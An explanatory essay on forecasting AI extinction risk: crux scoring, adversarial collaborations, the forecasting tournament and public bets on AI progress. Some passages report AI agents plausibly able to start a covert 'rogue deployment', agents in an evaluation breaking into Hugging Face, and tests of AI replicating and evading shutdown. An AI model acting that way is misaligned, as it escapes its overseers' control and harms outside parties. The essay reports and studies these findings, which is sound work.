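The Kapor–Kurzweil bet is a useful comparison because its detailed rules make it one of the most carefully designed bets on AI. Its score of 0.27% is roughly what you would get from someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1% and the computer's chance of passing at 43%, and who would raise their risk estimate to 1.2% after a pass or lower it to 0.85% after a failure. The five experts who assessed the question would, on average, have become slightly less worried after a pass. The 2029 result will probably do very little to change minds about AI risk.

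### How far to trust the scores

A few people can determine these averages. The top-scoring question ranked first because of one person's strong opinion, and the question about AI systems excluding people from ordinary life scored 3.55% mainly because of one superforecaster. That forecaster gave the event only a 0.5% chance but would raise their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened, which produced a POM VOI of 25%. The other seven must have averaged a POM VOI of only about 0.5%. They thought the event much more likely, but three would not have changed their estimates at all and one would have lowered theirs. Without the superforecaster's rating of this question, the interview questions for 2030 are about six times as informative as the popular ones instead of nine.

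McCaslin and colleagues kept the simple average, arguing that an outlier in such a small group may represent a real faction in the wider population. That is reasonable, but the order of the questions in the table is still unreliable, because no difference between any two questions was statistically significant in either group after a correction for multiple comparisons.

A more basic problem is that every update in the study was hypothetical. The forecasters reported what they thought they would believe after an event, and nobody has yet checked whether they would. Many struggled with the task, and their first answers often implied that extinction and the crux together were more likely than extinction alone, which is impossible. The survey then prompted them to try again.

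Their underlying estimates were also unstable. When seven of the superforecasters returned in early 2024 to assess combinations of four high-scoring questions, their average estimate of extinction risk had risen from 0.25% to 0.94%. Two people accounted for the increase, one of whom had gone from 1% to 4.2%. They may have been responding to eight months of AI news or to the exercise itself, but their estimates moved more than most of the questions were expected to move them.

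Considering a crux can itself change a person's view. Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, gives the example of someone who starts with a 10% estimate, considers one crux, and finds that their answers about it imply 13%. Molly treats the inconsistency as informative because thinking about the crux has helped the person find out what they believe. This is a sensible way to use a tree in a conversation, but it makes the score harder to interpret because the person's view has changed before anything has happened in the world.

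An event may also have effects that forecasters leave out. Will Aldred, a reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, was surprised that experts thought extinction more than twice as likely after a "warning shot", an alarming incident short of catastrophe, as without one. Such an incident would be evidence that AI is more dangerous than people had thought, but it might also frighten governments and companies into acting. Aldred didn't know which effect would be larger. If two forecasters disagree about that, the same incident could make one more worried and the other less.

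You can't work out how a combination of events would change a forecast by adding up the scores of the separate questions, because the events tend to occur together. The returning superforecasters gave a 2.8% chance that experts would consider extinction-level pathogens feasible and that AI would also cause mass deaths, as the two questions define them. If both happened, they would raise their average estimate from 0.94% to 6.2%. If all four events in the exercise happened, they would raise it about tenfold, and if none did, they would cut it by about 70%. Molly describes two imaginary people, one who sees two questions as nearly the same test of competent institutions and one who sees them as separate. The first person would learn almost nothing new from a second bet.

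### Finding cruxes more cheaply

The conditional trees study took more than 20 expert interviews and a team of question writers to produce 13 fully assessed questions, so a language model that could do the same work would be useful. An early test was encouraging. At a forecasting conference in 2023, Molly and a colleague, Rajashree Agrawal, asked half of the room to write cruxes for difficult questions and the other half to judge them. They mixed in cruxes from a version of GPT-3.5 that they had trained for the task. The judges, who did not know which cruxes were the model's, found those more informative on average. Molly acknowledges that the contest was very small.

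Dai and colleagues ran a much larger test that did not depend on anyone's stated updates. They took 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and asked eight language models for one crux on each, which had to resolve within a set 30-day period. They used another model to find when each crux had resolved, then compared the main question's average market price in the 24 hours before that moment with its average in the 24 hours after. Each crux resolved only one way, so they couldn't calculate its VOI, but the divergence between the two prices, averaged over many cruxes, is an estimate of the average VOI.

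The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.016 bits. A randomly chosen moment scored 0.007, and the moment with the largest price change, known only in hindsight, scored 0.129. Only three of the eight models did significantly better than random timing. But scores correlated strongly with general ability, so newer models will probably do better.

Small differences in wording could greatly change a crux's score. One question was whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6's crux was whether French police would identify or arrest a suspect, and DeepSeek-V3.1's was whether a suspect would be arrested and charged. The price moved when police arrested two people, so the first crux scored 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later, when traders already expected them, so the second crux scored only 0.002 bits. A bettor who adds a formal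 requirement to prevent disputes may likewise produce a question whose answer everyone already expects.

Dai and colleagues' method can't score cruxes for extinction because it requires a trustworthy market price for the main question, and no market on extinction can provide one. For AI risk, researchers still have to ask people how they would update their beliefs.

Reber and colleagues tested whether a model can predict what its own forecasts will depend on. They ran a forecasting model many times on the same question and defined a crux as a smaller question that got different answers in different runs and whose answer might have changed the conclusion. An assumption shared by every run was therefore not a crux, however important it was.

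They used 59 college basketball games, with nine runs each, and 15 questions from Metaculus on politics, economics and technology, with about 30 runs each. They looked for cruxes in three ways:

- They asked a model to predict the cruxes before seeing any of the runs.
- They extracted cruxes from a single run.
- They compared the runs two at a time and extracted the factual points on which each pair disagreed.

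They judged the predicted cruxes against those discovered by comparing many runs. They pooled the two sets, grouped cruxes that meant the same thing, and counted the share of groups containing cruxes from both sets. They then shuffled the "predicted" and "discovered" labels at random to see how much overlap to expect if the two sets were indistinguishable.

| Questions | Overlap of predicted and discovered cruxes | Overlap after shuffling |
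|---|---|---|
| Basketball games | 13.4% | 39.2% |
| Metaculus questions | 39.9% | 70.9% |

The predictions therefore differed systematically from what the forecasts disagreed about. For a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, the model predicted that free throws might be decisive, but its forecasts disagreed about, among other things, whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. Asking for more specific predictions did not increase the overlap. The Metaculus test was harder because the model had to predict the cruxes without the web searches used for the forecasts. For the basketball games, however, it had read all the scouting reports used for the forecasts.

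Reading one run worked better. In the basketball games, the cruxes found this way overlapped with the standard by 18.8%, compared with 25.1% after shuffling. On the Metaculus questions, they did as well as a random sample of the standard would. But a single run still missed most of the cruxes in the basketball games.

Asking a model to list cruxes is cheap, but this suggests it is probably not good enough. Comparing many runs costs more, though Reber and colleagues used a small specialised model to cut the cost of matching paraphrases by an estimated factor of 86. They counted every crux equally, so the predictions may have missed mostly minor points. They also did not test people, but their result is a reason to be cautious about interviews in which experts name their own cruxes in advance.

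A researcher could have a model write many forecasts about AI risk, collect the points where the forecasts differ, and ask people on both sides of the debate to score the most promising ones. People would still be needed because the points where a model's forecasts differ may not be the ones that divide LeCun and Yampolskiy.

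## How much near-term events can settle about AI risk

In the spring of 2023, 22 people who disagreed about AI risk spent eight weeks looking for near-term events that would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues organised this *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents try to agree in advance on the evidence that should change each person's view. Eleven participants, nine of them superforecasters, were sceptics who had put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1% in a tournament the year before. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers whom the organisers expected to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%.

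The participants read background material, argued on a private forum and had a video call every two weeks with someone from the other side, whose views they had to summarise. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. With the organisers, they came up with about 250 possible cruxes. They spent ten minutes forecasting each of 33 questions and an hour on each of another four.

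Participants' views barely moved. The median sceptic's estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's went from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six credited the political and public response to AI after GPT-4 came out. One of those three went from 60% to 30%, partly for this reason. So some of the small convergence came from the news rather than the debate.

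### Four explanations for the disagreement

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four possible reasons why the groups disagreed:

1. They had not engaged with each other enough, or did not understand each other's arguments.
2. They expected different things to happen by 2030.
3. They expected different things to happen in the longer run.
4. They had different views of the world that went beyond AI.

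The first explanation found little support. At the end, each side listed the best arguments for both positions, and the lists matched closely. Both sides knew, for example, that sceptics thought it would be very hard to kill every human, and that sceptics thought theoretical arguments deserved little weight without real cases. But people can summarise an argument without understanding it well, and some participants still complained that the other side had misunderstood them.

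The second explanation matters most to anyone planning a bet, but it accounted for little of the disagreement. The table lists some of the questions, with each group's median forecast and median percentage of maximum value of information (POM VOI). The last column shows the share of disagreement that the answer is expected to remove for the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant. This share is negative for divergent cruxes.

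| Event, by 2030 unless stated | Chance, concerned | Chance, sceptics | POM VOI, concerned | POM VOI, sceptics | Disagreement removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluator finds that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 1.35% | 0.90% | 5.35% |
| At least two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 2.04% | 0.00% | 2.11% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction risk at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 0.43% | 1.15% | 0.57% |
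| US growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 10% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.09% |
| World output grows by more than 15% in a year (by 2070) | 43% | 2% | 8.93% | 0.02% | −5.34% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 2.43% | 0.00% | −10.33% |

The answers should have narrowed the median pair's disagreement for 15 of the 37 forecasts, widened it for 15 and left it practically unchanged for seven. Someone who picked questions about AI without checking whether they were cruxes would therefore have been about as likely to push the two sides apart as to bring them together.

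On the question about world output, ten of the 22 participants would have become more worried about existential catastrophe after explosive growth, eight would have become less worried, and four would not have changed their estimates. Some thought a boom would show that people could control very powerful AI, while others thought it would show that dangerous AI was near. The bet on explosive growth between Moll, MacAskill and their partners has a similar threshold but covers only the United States. Economists may learn a great deal about growth from it, but people worried about extinction would draw opposite conclusions about the risk from the result.

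For each group, the most informative question for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would have learned most from a change among superforecasters, and the concerned group from a change among five alignment researchers, including Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers would have ignored the result. One sceptic, alias Gus, reasoned that if these researchers' arguments were unconvincing now, a change in their opinions should not matter much either.

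This might be deference to friends, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that people expect trusted peers to change their minds only after learning something important. If so, the result would be useful evidence, though it would not reveal what the peers had learned. It would also be a poor bet for persuading the other side, who trust different people.

The third explanation did much better. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive tasks by 2100, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. They also gave fairly similar chances to at least one very bad outcome from AI within a thousand years. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in average well-being. But the two groups expected them at very different times:

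| When the first such outcome happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450. Sceptics argued that robots would lag behind software, that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, and that society might choose not to deploy powerful AI widely. The agreement over a thousand years means less than it seems to, because the list includes outcomes much milder than extinction and nobody has a track record of forecasting so far ahead. Still, it suggests that many sceptics expect the danger to arrive later and are not confident that AI is safe.

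The evidence for the fourth explanation comes mostly from what people wrote. Sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned people tended to start from how often the arrival of a more intelligent species has been disastrous for others. Concerned people also put more trust in arguments with many theoretical steps. No event before 2030 could easily show which observation is the better starting point.

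From the forecasts and written arguments, Rosenberg and colleagues identified four drivers of the disagreement:

- how long it will take for AI to far surpass people in every relevant domain
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing all humans will remain difficult even for an advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger

### The best shared crux

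The question that should have removed the most disagreement was about METR, an organisation that tests whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. It was called ARC Evals in 2023. The question asks whether METR, or a project with similar aims, will conclude by 31 December 2030 that the best AI models can do all of the following:

1. devise effective strategies for autonomous replication
2. effectively acquire resources
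3. successfully evade deactivation when operating "in the wild", meaning outside a controlled environment

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its value with a sceptic called Blake and a concerned participant called Yael, the median pair on this question.

| | Chance of yes | Risk now | Risk if yes | Risk if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yael | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Blake | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |

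Yael and Blake start 22.7 percentage points apart. A "yes" would leave them about 30 points apart and a "no" about 19. The geometric mean of their odds puts the chance of a "yes" at 22%. Rosenberg and colleagues put the expected gap afterwards at 21.48 points, a reduction of 1.2. They seem to have calculated this by reducing the gap by 5.35%, but that percentage is the fall in a measure of disagreement based on KL divergence, not in percentage points. Averaging the two possible gaps, weighted by their probabilities, gives 21.7 points, a reduction of only one. On either calculation, about 95% of the gap remains.

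Almost all the narrowing would come from a "no", which would reassure Yael. A "yes" would push the pair further apart, because it would make Yael much more worried but hardly affect Blake. The median sceptic would raise their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1%, a stronger reaction than Blake's, but gave a "yes" only a 1% chance. Some of the concerned participants would have found a "yes" reassuring, since it would mean that evaluators had caught the danger in time.

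Near-term events can't easily settle the disagreement, partly because a person's current estimate of the risk must equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely they think each one is. Someone at 0.1% can't give more than a 10% chance to ending up at 1% or higher. Someone at 25% can give as much as a 76% chance to falling to 1%, if they would otherwise become certain of catastrophe. Honest sceptics must therefore expect to remain sceptics, and to see nearly all the convergence come from pessimists lowering their estimates.

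### Where the crux stands in late 2026

METR is not known to have concluded that any model meets all three parts, but its findings have moved in that direction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the assessment's main conclusion was that these agents plausibly had the means and a reason to begin a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents operates on its own without anyone knowing.

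The agents did worse on the third part. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* quotes METR's judgement that the agents could not have hidden a rogue deployment "of significant scale against an active investigation by the company". An agent does not meet the criterion if its developer can find it and switch it off.

A few months later, in July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into an outside company, Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. METR's president discussed the incident in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026). The break-in is strong evidence that agents can act dangerously without permission, but it does not show that they could copy themselves, pay for their own operation and survive a determined attempt to stop them.

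METR's newest findings concern a different ability, automating AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. If replication also becomes harder to measure, a "no" in 2030 might mean only that the tests were inadequate, and Yael would have less reason to be reassured.

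With four years left, the median sceptic's 1% chance of a "yes" looks too low. But people may still argue over the third part, because "successfully evade" deactivation could mean two different things. An AI could rent servers from several cloud companies and start new copies whenever one was shut down, or it might have to break into secured data centres that have the special hardware the best models need, which is much harder.

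### The forecasting tournament

The sceptics in the collaboration came from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The median AI expert put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap. The tournament also included many short-term questions, so the organisers could later check who had been right about those.

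Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that have resolved. Both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Yudkowsky and Christiano had also published forecasts on this result. The other three AI results in the table are scores on standard tests of competition mathematics (MATH), general academic knowledge (MMLU) and reading long texts (QuALITY).

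| What happened | Probability, superforecasters | Probability, experts | Favours the experts by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 to one |
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 to one |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 to one |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 to one |

These four results are far from independent, because the same few years of improvement in language models produced all of them. Multiplying their ratios as if they were independent would give about 65 to one in favour of the experts as judges of AI progress, but the real figure is probably much closer to that of a single result. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found a similar ranking over the following period. Superforecasters and the public underestimated the last 18 months of progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower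 progress than occurred, and most of the people who were too optimistic ran AI companies.

Over all 38 questions, however, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Experts had also expected faster progress in climate technology. They predicted that carbon-capture plants would be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Expecting rapid change made the experts' forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on carbon capture. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend.

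The institute then compared each participant's short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate forecasters were roughly as worried about 2100 as the least accurate.

This is a fair warning against assuming that someone with a good record on near-term bets can also judge the risk of extinction. But the test was weak, because the groups differed little in accuracy and the score mixed AI with hydrogen prices and bioweapons. It could easily have missed a modest link between understanding AI and judging its dangers. The result doesn't vindicate the sceptics either. Someone who gave the olympiad gold a 2% chance in 2022 was badly wrong about the speed of AI, the first of the four drivers, and has reason to reconsider any low estimate of risk that depended on slow progress.

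Many low estimates of AI risk did not depend on whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030. In the 2023 collaboration, that question had no value of information for the median sceptic, and only 0.29% of the maximum for the median concerned participant. Sceptics gave this outcome a 20% chance, compared with 10% among the concerned, so a person can lose a bet on mathematics and still have a consistent reason for not fearing extinction.

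### One result or many

Several bets should settle more than one bet would, but nobody knows how much more. Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask participants how they would react to several surprising events together. If every question removed 5.35% of the remaining disagreement, 13 questions would halve it. That estimate is optimistic, because few questions in the study came close to the METR one and related events tend to happen together. A run of bad news could still have a large effect, like the tenfold increase that superforecasters in the conditional trees study expected after four such events. A useful set of bets would cover different drivers, unlike the four AI results above, which nearly all measure speed.

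These are also people's predictions of their own reactions, and their actual changes in 2023 followed a different pattern. The median concerned participant expected their estimate to fall from 25% to about 23% if the METR question resolved "no" after seven years, but the group's median fell by five points in eight weeks, partly because of a political response to GPT-4. The study had asked about enforced international agreements to pause AI research for six months, but that question was not among the best. People may be poor at predicting which news will affect them, or many small signs together may affect them more than any event that fits into a resolution criterion.

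### Whether risk estimates moved in 2025 and 2026

The best source on how forecasts have actually changed is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed repeatedly since the summer of 2025. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers that 264 experts and superforecasters gave to the same question nine months apart. They predicted how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9.

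The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Superforecasters moved about twice as far, as one would hope from the group that had underestimated AI more. Still, 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, and 11% lowered theirs by more than one level. The scale also measures importance rather than danger, so someone could move up it after becoming more hopeful about AI.

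The panel's estimates of catastrophic risk date from May and June 2026 and appear to have no counterpart from 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, which is far less severe than extinction. The median expert's chance that AI causes one depends heavily on how fast AI improves by 2030:

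| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a similar catastrophe by 2100 a 12% chance. The panel's figures are no higher, even those that assume rapid progress. This is weak evidence that expert opinion hasn't changed, because the two groups are made up of different people.

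The fivefold difference between the rows suggests that the speed of AI progress may be a better crux than the 2023 results implied. Suppose an expert holds both of these estimates for 2100, considers only these two scenarios, and gives rapid progress a 25% chance. The expert's overall risk estimate is then 4%, and learning which scenario is true would be worth about 8% of the maximum. That is several times as much as the METR question was worth to the median participant in either group in 2023. The difference may be because the rapid scenario is a much bigger event than solving some mathematical problems or raising US growth to 4%. It would also be harder to adjudicate, and people who agreed that it had happened could still disagree about the AI's goals.

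Superforecasters have been more sceptical than experts about extinction, but they are at least as ready to expect a serious accident. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median expert gave 62%. Both groups thought that such an event, if it happens at all, has about an even chance of happening by 2035. A bet on a serious accident would therefore not divide the two groups in the way their views on extinction suggest.

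Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard on which several language models continually forecast catastrophic events, so the institute can now also follow risk estimates between surveys. If the models' estimates jump after an incident, researchers will be able to see when and by how much. Because these estimates come from models, researchers will still have to ask Blake and Yael whether the incident changed their minds.

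## Who changed their mind after bets on AI progress

The participants in those studies were mostly predicting how they would react to future events. Several people have bet publicly that AI would progress slowly and then had to react to what happened. Four of these bets are documented well enough to compare.

| Bet | Terms | Outcome | What the losing side said | What the losing side did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
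| Christiano against Yudkowsky, 2022 | Olympiad gold for an AI by 2025: 8% against 16%, no money | Gold in July 2025 | Progress had been near the 90th percentile of what Christiano expected | Christiano confirmed the result |
| Barnett and Besiroglu against two readers, 2022 | At most one of seven milestones by 2026 ($500 against $500) or by 2030 ($500 against $1,500) | Both conceded in 2023 | Barnett's timelines were too long and he had examined the milestones carelessly | Both men bet on fast progress against other people |
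| Caplan against Barnett, 2023 | A's on five of six exams by January 2029, $500 a side | Apparently open, but Caplan expects to lose | "Base rates have clearly failed me" | Caplan declined to concede |
| Litt against Besiroglu, 2025 | *Annals*-quality papers by March 2030, $750 against $250 | Litt conceded in August 2026 | AI could make up for the human skills it lacked | Litt kept arguing that models lack important mathematical skills |

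Everyone who lost these bets had bet on slow progress, but this is partly because people who expected too much from AI mostly won't lose until their deadlines arrive.

### The olympiad gold medal

In late 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano were arguing about how suddenly AI would become powerful. Christiano expected fairly continuous progress with a lot of investment beforehand, and Yudkowsky thought the future was harder to predict than that. They chose to bet on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students with six problems over two days, and staked only their reputations. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave it at least a 16% chance.

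Christiano and Yudkowsky had wanted more bets, especially one on something Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he could also make a surprising prediction. They found no clean disagreement that would resolve before the end of the world. Yudkowsky had named several events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as $10 trillion being spent on training a single model, or the world economy doubling over four years before the world ended. But Christiano also didn't expect the training run until people had already faced the danger. He offered to bet on several years of economic growth above 10% before 2045, but saw that Yudkowsky could hardly win that bet until the world was about to end.

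Olympiad gold was therefore the bet they could agree on, but not a good test of their main dispute. Christiano wrote that it mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. There was almost no trend to extrapolate, and few people had invested in automated theorem proving, so the result would be little evidence of whether progress is smooth in fields where many people compete. He was also uneasy that his own forecast was the extreme one.

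He did do something unusual, though, which was to announce in advance how he would update if he lost:

- His probability of transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25% to about 40%.
- His probability of a hard takeoff, in which AI becomes vastly more capable very quickly, would rise from 30% to about 50%.

Both changes roughly double the odds. To be consistent, someone who gives gold an 8% chance and would raise their probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40% if it happens must also expect to lower that probability to 23.7% if it doesn't. Learning the result was therefore worth about 0.8% as much as learning whether transformative AI would arrive by 2040. This POM VOI is low mainly because Christiano thought gold so unlikely.

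He also worked out how much credit each man would earn, measured as the difference between their base-2 logarithmic scores. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would earn log₂(16 / 8) = 1 bit, because he had given that outcome a 16% chance and Christiano had given it 8%. If none did, Christiano would earn log₂(92 / 84), or about 0.13 bits, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky had given it 84%. Christiano pointed out that Yudkowsky could have earned more by committing to a higher probability.

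At first Christiano added that observers who had trusted the two men equally should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano after a gold. A commenter thought a factor of 1.05 was more reasonable, since neither man seemed to have spent much time on the question. Christiano largely agreed and moved the remark to a footnote. Doubling the weight takes an observer from 50–50 to 67–33, while the commenter's factor takes them only to about 51–49.

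### Whether the gold met the terms

In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced a system that had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), a review of the announcements, gives both scores as 35 out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. Official IMO coordinators graded Google's answers. OpenAI had three former medallists grade its answers and required them to agree. The review also notes that prediction market odds had been against a gold that year.

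Christiano had already said what would make him concede, in a long comment on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The main conditions were:

1. The company must have written the software, built the computers and chosen the settings before the contest.
2. The system must work within the contest's limit of four and a half hours a day.
3. It may generate many candidate proofs, but must itself select a single one to submit.
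4. Only fully correct answers count towards the medal.

He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. Some traders wanted to test newer models on the 2024 problems, but according to Manifold, he replied that by then he would judge only by the 2025 contest.

As far as outsiders can tell, the results met these terms. Five fully correct answers earned the medal, and both companies reported keeping to the time limit. The mathematician Terence Tao warned that extra time, parallel attempts or choosing from many answers can make a contest far easier, and he declined to comment on results whose methods the companies had not disclosed beforehand. Christiano's conditions addressed most of these concerns, but he had to rely partly on the companies' accounts. A commenter on his original post reports that he confirmed the market's resolution in Yudkowsky's favour.

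Christiano had also given only a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem in any of the four contests. Neither system solved problem 6, the hardest in 2025, so his scepticism on that point held up. He earned no credit for it from Yudkowsky, who had never committed to a probability of his own.

It is unclear whether Christiano made the two updates he had announced. In his comment before the contest, he wrote that public progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. He blamed some of his low forecast on overestimating how hard tasks are in his own field (he had competed at the IMO). His first reaction in 2021 had been that gold by 2025 was completely out of reach. He raised the estimate to 8% within the week after looking at old problems and medal thresholds, without any new evidence about AI. Yudkowsky had not published a similar list of planned updates,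 so nobody can check whether he followed through. After the result, one reader commented that they had lost track of what the two men disagreed about.

Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) gives a reason not to change one's views much because of the medal itself. Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, rates the difficulty of olympiad problems, with 5 for easy and 50 for "brutal". The five solved problems were rated 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25, and the unsolved one was rated 50. An earlier version of Google's system had already solved a problem rated 30 that May, and its specialised AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. The contest therefore had almost no problems between those AI could already solve and those far beyond it. Epoch AI concluded that the real advance was in reliability, because the systems submitted one answer per problem and made no logical errors.

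This is a good argument about what people learned in July 2025, but Christiano made his forecast in early 2022. By his own standards, the surprise was all the progress over those three and a half years, most of which he had seen before the contest began. He should have been updating as it happened, which would have left only a small final update for the medal. Epoch AI's point does make the medal a weaker measure of which forecaster did better. Christiano had thought that a fairly traditional theorem prover might win gold in a year with convenient problems, so some of Yudkowsky's bit of credit came from the choice of problems that year.

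### Barnett and Besiroglu's seven milestones

In April 2022 a post on LessWrong argued that there was a more than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who both researched AI trends, thought this badly overstated and worried that it would push people into hasty action. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, offered to bet that no more than one of these events would happen by a deadline:

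- An AI scores above 80% on every subject in MMLU, a test of academic knowledge.
- A company trains a single model with more than 10³⁰ operations, or on hardware that would cost $1 billion to rent.
- An AI scores above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator.
- An AI solves more than 80% of the competition-level tasks in APPS, a programming test, on its first attempt.
- An AI wins olympiad gold.
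- A robot loads and empties a dishwasher at about human speed without breaking anything.
- Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

One reader, Tomás B., took the bet for the start of 2026 at even odds. Another, Nathan Helm-Burger, took the bet for 2030 and staked $1,500 against $500, so he needed at least a 75% chance of two milestones to break even on average. As another commenter objected, the 2030 bet barely contradicted the post Barnett and Besiroglu were answering. Its author had claimed a 30% chance of something much more extreme, so someone could agree and still refuse the bet. Barnett expected to lose the 2030 bet and took it because the odds were good.

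The post's author responded by retracting the alarm, partly because the offer seemed a more constructive way to argue. The bet's first visible effect was therefore to make someone who expected fast AI progress back down, even though the side that expected slow progress soon gave up on the disputed forecast.

Barnett began to change his mind within months, after a large jump in scores on MATH. He downloaded the problems and found that many were routine exercises, some easy enough for existing calculators. He cut his estimated chance of winning to 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030, but moved his median date for AGI by only a few years, because he had mainly learned that the test was easy. In November he wrote that he would probably lose. He conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and paid. Besiroglu did not concede until 23 December 2023. One of the winners accepted the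 money on condition that he could return it if the milestones were not reached. The July 2025 gold medals were later one of the two events the winners needed.

Barnett gave an unusually thorough explanation in a comment on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*. He wrote that "my AI timelines were simply too long" and that he had not thought carefully about the milestones. Existing trends already suggested he would lose. The computing used for training was doubling every six months, and would easily pass his threshold if that continued for another three and a half years. Programs could pass the APPS tests with incorrect code, and 100,000 miles is not far, since most people drive much further in a lifetime. The dishwashing robot was the only prediction he still thought was sound.

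Barnett shortened his timelines but didn't adopt the view he had bet against. His median estimate for AI that scores very highly on college exams moved from about 2030 to 2025, and his median for AI that radically transforms human life moved from about 2070 to 2047. A reader argued that losing a bet against short timelines should make him accept them. Barnett replied that his basic picture had not changed, and that wars, regulation and other obstacles could delay the transformation even after impressive software arrived. He was right that the loss didn't prove the opposing view correct. Many moderate views also implied that two milestones were likely by 2026, so reaching them was only weak evidence for the extreme view over the moderate ones.

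Barnett also worried that people would use the result to call him deeply wrong, and said that he had never been very confident of winning. His claim is believable because he had said before conceding that he expected to lose the 2030 bet, though any loser has a motive to make such a claim.

### Caplan's economics exams

By January 2023, two months before he conceded the milestone bet, Barnett was already betting on fast AI progress against Bryan Caplan, who had given ChatGPT a D on one of his labour economics midterms. Caplan wrote in *AI Bet!* that he was confident because he thought at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise.

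By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice and grade them as if a student had written them. Barnett wins $500 if the AI earns an A or A− on at least five, and otherwise Caplan wins $500. Barnett paid his stake at the start. Because Caplan has a stake in the grades he gives, Barnett can appeal to Alex Tabarrok, Caplan's colleague, who can throw out an unfair exam and replace it with an older one.

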